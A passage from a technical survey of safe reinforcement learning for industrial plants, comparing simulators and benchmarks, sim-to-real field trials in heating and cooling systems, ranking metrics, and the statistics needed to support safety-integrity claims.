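Other simulators start from the equations of real equipment. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, offer a set of chemical processes that includes a stirred tank, an extraction column and a crystalliser. In the tank, a chemical A turns into B and releases heat, and the agent sets the temperature of the cooling water. With the constants grouped together, the temperature $T$ of the tank follows

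$$\frac{dT}{dt} = k_1 (T_f - T) + k_2\, C_A\, e^{-k_3/T} + k_4 (T_c - T).$$

The first term is the effect of fresh liquid flowing in at temperature $T_f$, and the last is that of cooling water at temperature $T_c$. The middle term is the heat of the reaction, which depends on the concentration $C_A$ and rises steeply as the tank gets hotter. More heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so the tank can become unstable. The positive constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ depend on the flow, the liquid, the reaction and the cooling coil.

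Users can add disturbances and limits. The safety measure in *PC-Gym* is the probability that a run breaks any limit at any step:

$$P_{\text{violation}} = 1 - P(\text{all limits hold at every step}).$$

This measure is stricter than average cost. However, the paper demonstrates limits only through penalties in the reward, and its main comparison is about holding a target rather than safety.

In that comparison, three standard algorithms were trained for 50,000 steps each and then compared with a model predictive controller that was given the simulation's equations and all future disturbances. No real controller could have that information, so the predictive controller's score serves as an upper limit. DDPG came closest to that score on the stirred tank, and SAC came closest on the extraction column. PPO, which many methods in the standard safety suites build on, missed two of three targets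 on the tank by a constant amount and had a large steady error on the column.

Each algorithm was trained with only one seed and default settings, so the ranking could easily change. The steady error is a more general concern. In their process-engineering survey, Bloor and colleagues note that plants need controllers that settle exactly on the target, and that standard reinforcement learning does nothing specific to ensure this.

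Training for 50,000 steps would take about two weeks of plant time in the tank, where each step lasts 25 seconds, and 5.7 years in the extraction column, where each step lasts an hour.

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993, is much larger, with 52 measured quantities, 12 that a controller can adjust, and 21 standard disturbances. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses it together with a simulated paper mill to measure how often a controller that goes into service turns out to be unsafe. Each Tennessee Eastman episode has 960 steps of three minutes, or two days in total. The test conditions are 70% normal and 30% stressed by faults such as noise and sticking valves. The results are averages over both plants.

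| Controller | Unsafe after deployment |
|---|---|
| PPO | 29.4% |
| PID, the ordinary feedback controller | 22.3% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.2% |
| CPO | 12.8% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% |

The constrained learning methods did better than the ordinary controllers and about as well as a predictive controller designed for uncertainty. The gap between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is within the margin of error. Jang and colleagues' method tests a finished policy under simulated stress, then approves it, rejects it or falls back on a conventional controller. It reduced the unsafe share to 4.4% on average and 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman. The share rose to 19.4% when operating conditions differed by 30% from those the researchers had planned for.

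What counts as unsafe here is less strict than it sounds. Each run gets the score

$$1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\text{CVaR} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right),$$

where $v$ is the violation rate, CVaR measures the worst cases, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the episode. A run fails if the score is below 0.8, and a controller is unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail. A violation rate of 30% takes off only 0.15, so such a run could still pass if the other two terms took off no more than 0.05. An operator with a hard pressure limit would need the violations on their own.

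A comparison with conventional control also depends on how well the conventional controller is tuned. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, took more care over tuning than most. The simulated plant is Column A, a standard model of a 40-stage distillation column with 82 state variables. Rosenthal chose the PID settings by comparing the results of several tuning methods. For the predictive controller, he tried a wide range of penalties on control moves and found no single setting that worked best both near the normal operating point and far from it.

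The new controller in this study is a language model with no training on the column. Every five minutes it proposes purity targets for the two products, and the predictive controller carries them out. The language model therefore works at the supervisory level, above the existing controllers. When the column had to reach new targets away from normal conditions, the total deviation was at most 36% of what the predictive controller produced alone. When the column had to hold its targets against disturbances, the deviation was about ten times as large.

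Rosenthal also tested a safety gate, a program that copies the column's state before each proposal takes effect, simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine constraints. If any constraint fails, the column keeps the last approved targets. Where the language model had abandoned its targets, the gate reduced the near-worst deviation from 11.5 to 0.77. But except for future changes in the feed, the gate's simulation is the same as the one that stands in for the plant. A gate on a real column would have to rely on a less accurate simulation.

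The gate intervened 590 times in a series of 250 runs, mostly because of how the test was designed. In 534 of these cases, the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so tiny deviations counted as violations. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to choose the targets, the limits and the gate's rule together. Benchmark designers likewise have to consider the targets when they define the cost function, because a limit set at the operating target will produce many violations that endanger nothing.

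An inexpensive way to check a simulated result is to repeat it in a more detailed simulator. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on simplified, fast models of a power plant. The agent had to follow changes in demand without breaking temperature limits, and it left some demand unmet when meeting it would have been unsafe. Adjustable penalty weights led to fewer violations than fixed ones. The researchers then ran the trained agent on a full-detail simulator and described the results as promising for real use. Such a test can reveal errors in the simplified model, but not errors that both simulators share.

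### Planning problems with known answers

SafeOR-Gym covers operating decisions made above the level of controlling valves and temperatures. Its nine tasks include scheduling batches in a chemical plant, switching generators on and off, running batteries on a power grid, maintaining compressors and blending liquids to meet a quality standard. Unlike the Industrial Benchmark, it records constraint violations as a cost separate from the reward, so constrained reinforcement learning methods can be applied directly.

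Many of these violations never happen in the simulated plant. Suppose the agent orders a batch of 80 units when there is only enough stock for 50. The program reduces the batch to 50 and adds a cost proportional to the 30 units removed. If 50 is below the smallest batch the equipment can handle, the plant makes nothing. The cost therefore partly measures how much correction the agent needs, and a low cost does not mean the agent would be safe without these corrections.

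The costs also mix different kinds of failure. In the maintenance task, unmet demand and neglected repairs both add to the cost, while in the batch-scheduling tasks, unmet demand lowers the reward. A total cost of 25 therefore means something different in each task.

Ramanujam and colleagues call a task reasonably solved if a method gets within 35% of the best possible reward and keeps its cost below 25. At least one of eight methods reasonably solved each of five cases: inventory, generators, grid batteries, and compressor maintenance with and without random breakdowns. None reasonably solved the other three cases they tabulate, which are blending and two batch-scheduling tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian, the best method overall, kept its cost below 25 in five cases and reasonably solved three.

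The researchers attribute this to the abrupt effects that small changes in an action can have in these tasks. A slightly larger batch may need a machine that is already busy, which makes the whole order impossible, and the consequences may appear many steps later. Methods that improve a policy through small adjustments work poorly when results change this abruptly. In the blending task, both reward and cost fluctuated throughout training for some methods.

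These failures look worse because ordinary optimisation software solves the predictable tasks exactly. A plant with such a problem therefore has little reason to install a learning agent. The case for learning is stronger when breakdowns, demand or prices are uncertain. Of the cases in the table, only the maintenance task with breakdowns has random events, and most methods scored about the same on it as on the version without breakdowns.

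### Which plant properties the simulators include

The table compares the set-ups described above. "Dulac-Arnold suite" is the suite of disturbed robot tasks.

| Property | Industrial Benchmark | Dulac-Arnold suite | PC-Gym | Tennessee Eastman and paper mill | Column A | SafeOR-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5 to 9 steps | adjustable | slow response only | adjustable for the paper mill | slow response only | processing and delivery times |
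| Hidden state | 14 of 20 values | noise, failing sensors | noise | noise, sticking valves | part of 82 values | little |
| Drift | moving setpoint | body changes between episodes | if the user adds it | adjustable for the paper mill | changes in the feed | changing demand and prices |
| Hard limits | none | counted, not enforced | chosen by the user | part of a combined score | nine, checked in advance | costs, with impossible actions corrected |
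| Irreversible damage | no | no | no | not scored | no | no |
| Existing controller | optional logs from one | logs from partly trained agents | predictive controller as a rival | conventional controller as a fallback | conventional controllers below the agent | none |

The Industrial Benchmark and the combined test in the Dulac-Arnold suite have the most realistic delays and hidden state, but neither sets limits that the agent could break. In the set-ups with stricter limits, the agent either doesn't learn on the plant, as in Column A, or has its impossible actions corrected, as in SafeOR-Gym. An engineer who wants to test safe exploration on a slow, partly hidden process would have to build the test, for example by adding delayed readings to PC-Gym and counting violations from the first training step.

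None of these simulators carries damage caused by the agent from one episode to the next. The Dulac-Arnold suite can imitate wear by changing the simulated body a little in each episode, but it does so on a schedule that doesn't depend on how the agent treats the machine. Even BurnSim replaces a wrecked turbine with a new one. A simulator could make damage accumulate across episodes and end training permanently when the machine fails. The score would then measure how much an agent can learn before it wears out its only machine.

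## Do simulated results hold on a real plant?

The most direct test is to run the same controllers in a simulator and on the plant it models, and score them the same way. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt did this with a factory heating network. Their learned controller performed better than the plant's ordinary control rules in simulation but worse on the plant.

### The heating network at the ETA Research Factory

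Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The ETA Research Factory is a test site with real industrial equipment, and the heating network in the trial supplies both production processes and the building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a gas boiler makes only heat. The network also has two heat stores, called the active storage and the buffer. A controller can charge or discharge the active storage. The buffer sits between the producers and consumers of heat, and no controller operates it directly.

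The top of the buffer should be at 70 °C during production and 55 °C at other times. The middle has to stay within safety limits of 45 to 85 °C during production and 40 to 85 °C otherwise. If it leaves this range, a backup controller with the ordinary rules takes over from the agent until the temperature is back within the limits. The lower limit is far below the target, so the agent can supply heat at much too low a temperature without triggering the backup.

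The agent works at the supervisory level, while local controllers operate the pumps and valves. Every three minutes, the agent gives one of three commands to each of four devices, for a total of 81 possible combinations. The boiler and the two heat and power units can be off or run at one of two preset temperatures, and the active storage can charge, discharge or stay idle. To limit wear, the program makes each heat and power unit run for at least three hours once it has started.

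The agent learned in a simulator using PPO. Its reward subtracts the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, along with weighted penalties for temperature deviations, switching devices on and running them too briefly. The researchers chose the weights using the ordinary rules as a reference. With this reward, the agent could let the supply temperature deviate in order to lower costs.

The researchers calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, the simulator's total electricity was off by 6% and total gas by 5%. An earlier simulator of the same network, from Lademann, Clement and colleagues' *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, underestimated these totals by 13.3% and 11.6% over 24 hours.

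The table compares the learned agent with the ordinary rules over 90 simulated days and three real days. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
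| Mean running time of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the agent cut operating costs by 18% and kept the supply slightly closer to its target. On the plant, operating costs were about 4% higher with the agent than with the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. The ranking of the two controllers also reversed on energy efficiency. It did not change for running time or emissions, but the agent's advantage in emissions shrank from 9% to 1%.

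The simulator predicted the rules' results much better than the agent's. The rules had a temperature shortfall of 1.1 K both in simulation and on the real plant, and their cost was 6% lower on the plant. The agent's shortfall rose from 0.9 K in simulation to 3.5 K on the plant, and its cost was 19% higher. Demand and energy prices over three days can differ from those over 90, so these percentages do not measure the simulator's error exactly. Still, an operator who had checked the simulator only against the existing rules would have overestimated how well it predicted the agent's results.

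### Comparing runs of different lengths

Total reward is a poor way to compare the simulated and real runs. It adds up over time, so a 90-day run normally has a much more negative total than a three-day run. It also depends on how much heat is stored at the start, which the researchers could set in the simulator but not on the plant.

They therefore proposed the five measures in the upper rows of the table, which do not grow with the length of the run. Cost and emissions are per unit of energy, and efficiency is useful energy output divided by energy input. Running time is an average, and longer running times mean fewer starts and less wear. The temperature measure counts only deviations below the target, because slightly exceeding it causes no problem for supply.

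These measures reduce the influence of the starting state but do not remove it. Suppose one run starts with 5,000 litres of stored water 20 degrees warmer than in the other run, which gives it about 116 kWh of extra heat. If the run uses up that heat while delivering 3,000 kWh over three days, almost 4% of the energy it delivers was already stored at the start. A difference of this size would be enough to explain the gap in operating cost on the plant. Over 90 days at the same daily demand, the share would be only about 0.1%.

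The gap in supply temperature is harder to explain this way. If the buffer started 20 degrees too cold and warmed steadily over six hours, that would add about 0.8 K to the shortfall in a plain average over three days, but the shortfall was 2.4 K larger under the agent than under the rules. The trial's evidence that the agent supplied heat less reliably is therefore stronger than its evidence that the agent cost more to run.

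### What might have caused the gap

The agent behaved much the same in both settings. It kept the active storage switched on, alternated often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This slowed temperature changes in the network and so made it more stable, but the agent did not take advantage of changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute the missed savings mainly to the lack of forecasts in the agent's inputs, the weighting of the reward and the discounting of later rewards.

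The agent had these weaknesses in the simulator too, so they can't explain why the results were worse on the plant. A more likely cause is an error in the simulated storage. Hot water lies above cooler water in layers, and each tank has only three temperature sensors, so the amount of stored heat is hard to determine. The agent relied heavily on the storage. However, the trial did not separate the effect of the storage from other causes. Several calibrated values also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model or the measurements had other errors.

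The calibration check also didn't measure what went wrong. A simulator can predict total gas use over two days to within 5% and still predict the wrong temperature at any given hour. The researchers checked the earlier simulator with the ordinary rules in control, so the check covered only the conditions those rules produce. A better check would compare temperatures as well as energy totals and include the unusual conditions a learned agent creates, such as frequent switching between charging and discharging.

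The trial tested one trained policy on one plant for three days, which is too little to show how large the gap between simulation and reality usually is. It also did not test safe exploration, because the agent had finished learning before it was used on the plant. Lademann and colleagues think that learning on the plant itself is feasible but would require safe exploration methods that need little data.

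The researchers tested more controllers than the table shows. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains simulated and real results for the learned agent, model predictive control and a market-based controller, in which parts of the system bid to supply or use energy. Readers can therefore calculate the five measures for these controllers and check whether their ranking in simulation held on the plant. With so few controllers, even a perfect match would be weak evidence that simulation ranks controllers correctly, but a reversal among the best ones would matter to anyone choosing a controller by its simulated score.

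### Trials that learned on live equipment

Other teams let their controllers learn on working cooling or heating systems, without a simulator. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues controlled the fans and cooling-water valves on a server floor at Google (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, 2018). Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues heated an occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025).

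| Site | Learning on the live system | Main limits | Length of test | Result against the existing controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server floor | three hours of random exploration, then further updates | range and speed of fan and valve changes | about a day for each learned controller | about 9% lower cost |
| Two cooling plants | daily retraining with occasional exploration | 59 limits on actions, 24 on readings | three months at each site | 9% and 13% less energy |
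| Occupied house | continual updates without deliberate exploration | range of heating power, with the thermostat still in operation | 23 usable days | 22% less energy |

On the server floor, every fan speed and valve opening took a small random step every 30 seconds. If $u_t$ is the present setting, the next one was

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

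If a fan is limited to 40% to 80% of its full speed and to changes of at most 5 points per step, a random change of +4 at 78% takes it only to 80%, because the formula cuts off the rest. The limits apply to the fans and valves, not to the temperature, so safety depended on choosing a suitable range. Lazic and colleagues based the range on records of earlier operation, so they knew which settings had been safe, even though the agent started without a model of the server floor.

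After three hours of random exploration, the program had enough data for a simple linear model and used it to plan the settings. Lazic and colleagues also tried a model trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. When temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, the controller using this second model cost 7% more to run than the one using the first. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings. A third model was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always chose the best action according to its current model. The controller using this third model cost 27% more to run than the one trained on random exploration.

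The 9% saving over the existing controllers is less certain because the learned controllers ran for about a day each and the existing ones for a week. Part of the saving also came from controlling the air temperature near the servers directly. When the learned controller had the same type of temperature target as the existing ones, it saved 6%. The existing controllers were also cheaper when both the server load and the incoming water temperature were low.

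Luo and colleagues' trials were longer and had a stronger design. The researchers alternated between the agent and the existing rules, usually daily, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which makes the savings of 9% and 13% more convincing.

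Every five minutes, their agent considered about 100,000 actions that met all the fixed limits on actions. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the readings that had limits of their own, such as temperatures. The agent rejected an action unless

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma_c$ measures how much the networks disagree, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 °C, the average prediction is 9.4 °C and $\alpha$ is 1. The action passes if the disagreement is 0.4 degrees, but not if it is 0.8. Among the actions that passed, the agent usually chose one with low predicted energy use and little uncertainty. Now and then it explored by favouring actions whose energy use was uncertain.

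This filter lets the agent explore but does not guarantee safety, because all the networks can be wrong in the same way. The agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Both sometimes broke the limits, partly because the engineers had made some of them too tight. The building management system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

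At first, the networks often predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, without using the agent's actions. The historical records came from fixed rules that rarely varied their actions, and the same lack of variation could undermine Dalal and colleagues' safety layer on a plant. Luo and colleagues tested whether the networks used the actions by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. This is also an easy way to test a plant simulator.

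*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not accept cooling at Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not ordinary predictive control. Lazic and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, but it learns a model by exploring and then uses predictive control, so it fits both descriptions.

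### Heating an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate a month of recorded heating. The agent then ran the heat pump from late January to late February 2025, choosing a new thermostat setting every hour and updating its model as it went. They compared it with a predictive controller that had run in the same house two winters earlier.

The agent used 22% less energy than the existing controller, and the predictive controller used 20% less. But the agent left the occupants slightly less comfortable, and the predictive controller did better once the researchers took comfort into account. Each figure comes from 23 days, in different winters, so the two-point difference does not establish which controller uses less energy.

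The agent's model also predicted at one point that sunshine would cool the house. Mulayim and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the lack of deliberate exploration, because ordinary operation varied too little to separate the effects of sun, heating and outdoor temperature. Avoiding exploration kept the house comfortable during learning but left the agent with a worse model. The controller still saved energy under the test conditions despite these errors.

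Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier residential trials, with 43 days of testing in total. These provide some evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work well on real equipment. In the longest, a 30-day test in a Swiss demonstration building, an agent trained in a simulator cut energy use by 26% to 32% without reducing comfort. However, this saving alone does not show how accurately the simulator had predicted it.

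Real systems also fail in ways that few benchmarks include. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial building where predictive control saved over 50% of the energy and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Many of the controller failures there came from problems such as communication errors, not from the algorithms.

A control mistake in a building usually makes people too warm or too cold before it damages anything, but chemical plants have stricter limits on quality and safety. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control (2025)*, researchers typically can't collect enough data from a chemical plant to train an agent, and detailed plant models are often too slow to generate it. The paper proposes using the agent to improve existing operating recipes, which consist of simple steps such as raising a temperature steadily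 until a condition is met. This gives the agent less freedom, but engineers can still read and check the result.

The three live-learning trials cannot show whether simulated results carry over to a real plant, because none had a simulator to predict the outcome. The Darmstadt trial had a simulator, but its agent did not learn on the plant. A full test of a safe-exploration benchmark would need to use simulation to forecast the violations during learning, then count the violations that occur as the agent learns on the plant.

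### Do rankings carry over?

A simulator that gets absolute scores wrong may still rank controllers correctly. Robotics has more evidence on this than industry, because a laboratory can run the same policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of its surroundings.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a 3D scan of the same room. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality.

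The main cause was an error in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, so they scored well in simulation but failed in reality when they tried the same thing. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. They chose the new settings to raise this correlation, so it might be lower for models they had not tested.

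This result matters for safety benchmarks because they are often meant to measure collisions. Agents trained to maximize reward will tend to find any contact whose severity the simulator underestimates. The simulator may then overestimate the reward of the most dangerous policies and underestimate the harm they would cause.

Another study also found that simulated results matched real ones better when the simulation resembled the real set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations (2023)* compared simulated and real robot-control results on four tasks. Scores from a standard benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, so methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. In a simulation built to resemble the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

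Some newer simulators predict well how policies rank in real tests. In *MolmoSpaces (2026)*, simulated scores for picking up objects had a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 real tasks. *DREAM (2026)* reports that a simulation reconstructed from the real scene put three types of policy in the correct order on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. But *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties (2026)* found a Kendall's tau of 0.60 between the simulated and real rankings of five policies. If there were no ties, 8 of the 10 pairs of policies were in the right order.

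A reversal matters more when the real difference is large. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation (2024)* therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real scores $R_i$ and simulated scores $S_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference among its reversed pairs and averages these values over all policies. Suppose A succeeds in 80% of real trials, B in 75% and C in 40%. If the simulator reverses A and B, the MMRV is $(0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3$, or about 0.03. If it reverses B and C, the MMRV is about 0.23. An ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake could lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

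The same reasoning applies to the heating network in Darmstadt. With only two controllers, the MMRV of a reversed pair equals the real difference between them. The order was reversed for both operating cost, with an MMRV of 0.3 cents per kWh, and supply temperature, with an MMRV of 2.4 K. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation (2026)* sensibly uses the MMRV alongside two ordinary correlations, because each can hide a different kind of error.

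A worst-case score in simulation may predict how policies rank in reality better than an average score does. In one comparison of five robot policies, *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer (2025)* found a rank correlation of −0.3 between simulated results and real performance under disturbances. Using an estimate of each policy's worst-case performance instead raised the correlation to 0.9 for simulations with disturbances and 0.3 for those without. Five policies are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports testing whether worst-case scores are also better predictors on industrial plants.

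### The missing test for safe exploration

No published study appears to have ranked several safe-exploration methods on a benchmark, then let the same methods learn on the real system and checked whether the ranking held. The robotics studies above mostly rank finished policies by how often they complete a task. A simulator that predicts those rankings well may still fail to predict which method causes the most violations while it learns.

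*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which teams used an extended version of safe-control-gym to design controllers that flew a small drone through gates. The organisers also tested the controllers on real drones. A flight counted as successful only if the drone hit nothing and violated no constraint. Before the competition, the organisers had flown seven test controllers 30 times each and found that real and simulated flight paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

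Only three teams placed, which is too few to test whether rankings transfer from simulation to real drones. A random ranking of three controllers would be correct one time in six. The competition also compared complete engineering solutions rather than learning methods. One finalist combined a path planner with a small neural network that estimated the drone's mass, so its result is weak evidence of how CPO or a Lagrangian method would perform.

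*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge (2024)* describes another competition, in which the three best teams all did considerably worse on the real robot than in simulation. The robots could still play complete games, but only after the organisers had tuned the teams' solutions by hand. Because the teams had needed so much help, the organisers based the final result on the simulated games alone.

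Testing safe-exploration rankings on a large plant would be slow because each method would have to learn there more than once. If each run took three months, as in Luo and colleagues' trials, comparing five methods with five runs each would occupy one building for more than six years. Tests on small machines, such as the race car used by Wendl and colleagues, would be faster and cheaper. They could show whether simulated violations during learning predict real ones, but researchers would still have to repeat the comparison on slower equipment with industrial sensors and controls.

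## How much testing would a safety claim about a plant need?

Learning agents break limits often enough that testers can count the violations in a trial. But serious accidents are so rare that a trial of practical length will probably contain none, even if the policy is unacceptably dangerous. A trial without accidents still puts an upper bound on the accident rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability $p$ of a dangerous failure in each episode, and it completes $n$ independent episodes without one. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer can rule out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

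$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation replaces $\ln(1-p)$ with $-p$, which is accurate for small $p$. This result is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 10,000 drone episodes that Yun and colleagues recorded without a failure therefore show a failure rate of at most 3 per 10,000 episodes. A machine that ran ten such episodes a day could still fail about once a year.

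If a plant runs continuously and fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the same reasoning gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours would take 3 million hours of operation without one, or about 340 years. A hundred identical plants running at the same time would accumulate those hours in about three and a half years.

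A policy that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. After one failure, the test has to continue to a total of about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, if a plant's sensors miss a failure, the hour in which it happened is counted as failure-free.

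### Failure rates in the safety standard

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), each level is a target probability of dangerous failure for one safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. The target is per demand for functions that act only when needed, and per hour for functions that work continuously.

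An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free history would support each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figures, which are given here for 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million |
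| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each band. The 340-year test therefore belongs to the lowest of the four levels, and even the least strict end of that level, one failure in 100,000 hours, would require 34 years of testing.

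The levels apply to safety functions. A learning agent used to save fuel is not normally a safety function, but it becomes one if engineers rely on it to prevent an accident.

### Ways around the arithmetic

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates such software needs. Their example is a control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

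They also examined several shortcuts, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere at once, so there is even less reason to expect a steady trend.

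Another shortcut is to take a majority vote among three separately written programs. If each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, two will fail together at a rate of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, the system's failure probability could be as high as $10^{-2}$ per hour. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Showing by experiment that shared errors are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Two neural networks trained in the same simulator can share errors because the simulator's flaws affect both.

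The most promising exception for plants is a slow system that engineers can test quickly. A controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 12 million decisions in 3 million hours. If a computer could simulate and check each decision in a tenth of a second, the test would take about two weeks. Butler and Finelli accept this in principle, but warn that slower systems usually need more computing time per decision, and that someone has to determine whether each decision was right.

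Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves. The calculation requires the same software, hardware and operating conditions throughout, so if an agent keeps learning, the count of test hours starts again with every update. The chance of failure also has to stay constant, but a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run correctly for 35,040 hours and failed the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours. Like those short runs, benchmarks that restart every 1,000 steps can't reveal a problem that builds up over months.

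Engineers disagree about how far this criticism applies. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept failure rates for software in a safety assessment. Littlewood takes a middle position in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, arguing that science can justify only relatively modest claims.

### The chance that the simulator is wrong

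Simulated hours are cheap, but they only measure failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a fault which would cause an accident once every 1,000 hours. The expected accident rate is then at least

$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

ten times the target of one per million hours. More simulation can't reduce this figure, because the omitted fault would never appear in it.

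Real operation can reveal faults that a simulator leaves out. If a plant runs for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without an accident, the engineer can rule out with 95% confidence a fault that causes an accident once per 1,000 hours or more often. Long simulations and short real trials therefore complement each other, though a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours would probably go undetected in both.

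ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), treats the simulator as needing its own safety case. Engineers should state what the simulator is for, show which faults it can reveal, check its code and compare its output with the real system. The report suggests running the same scenarios first with a simulated controller, then the real software and then the real hardware. Physical tests can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

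### Protection that doesn't depend on the agent

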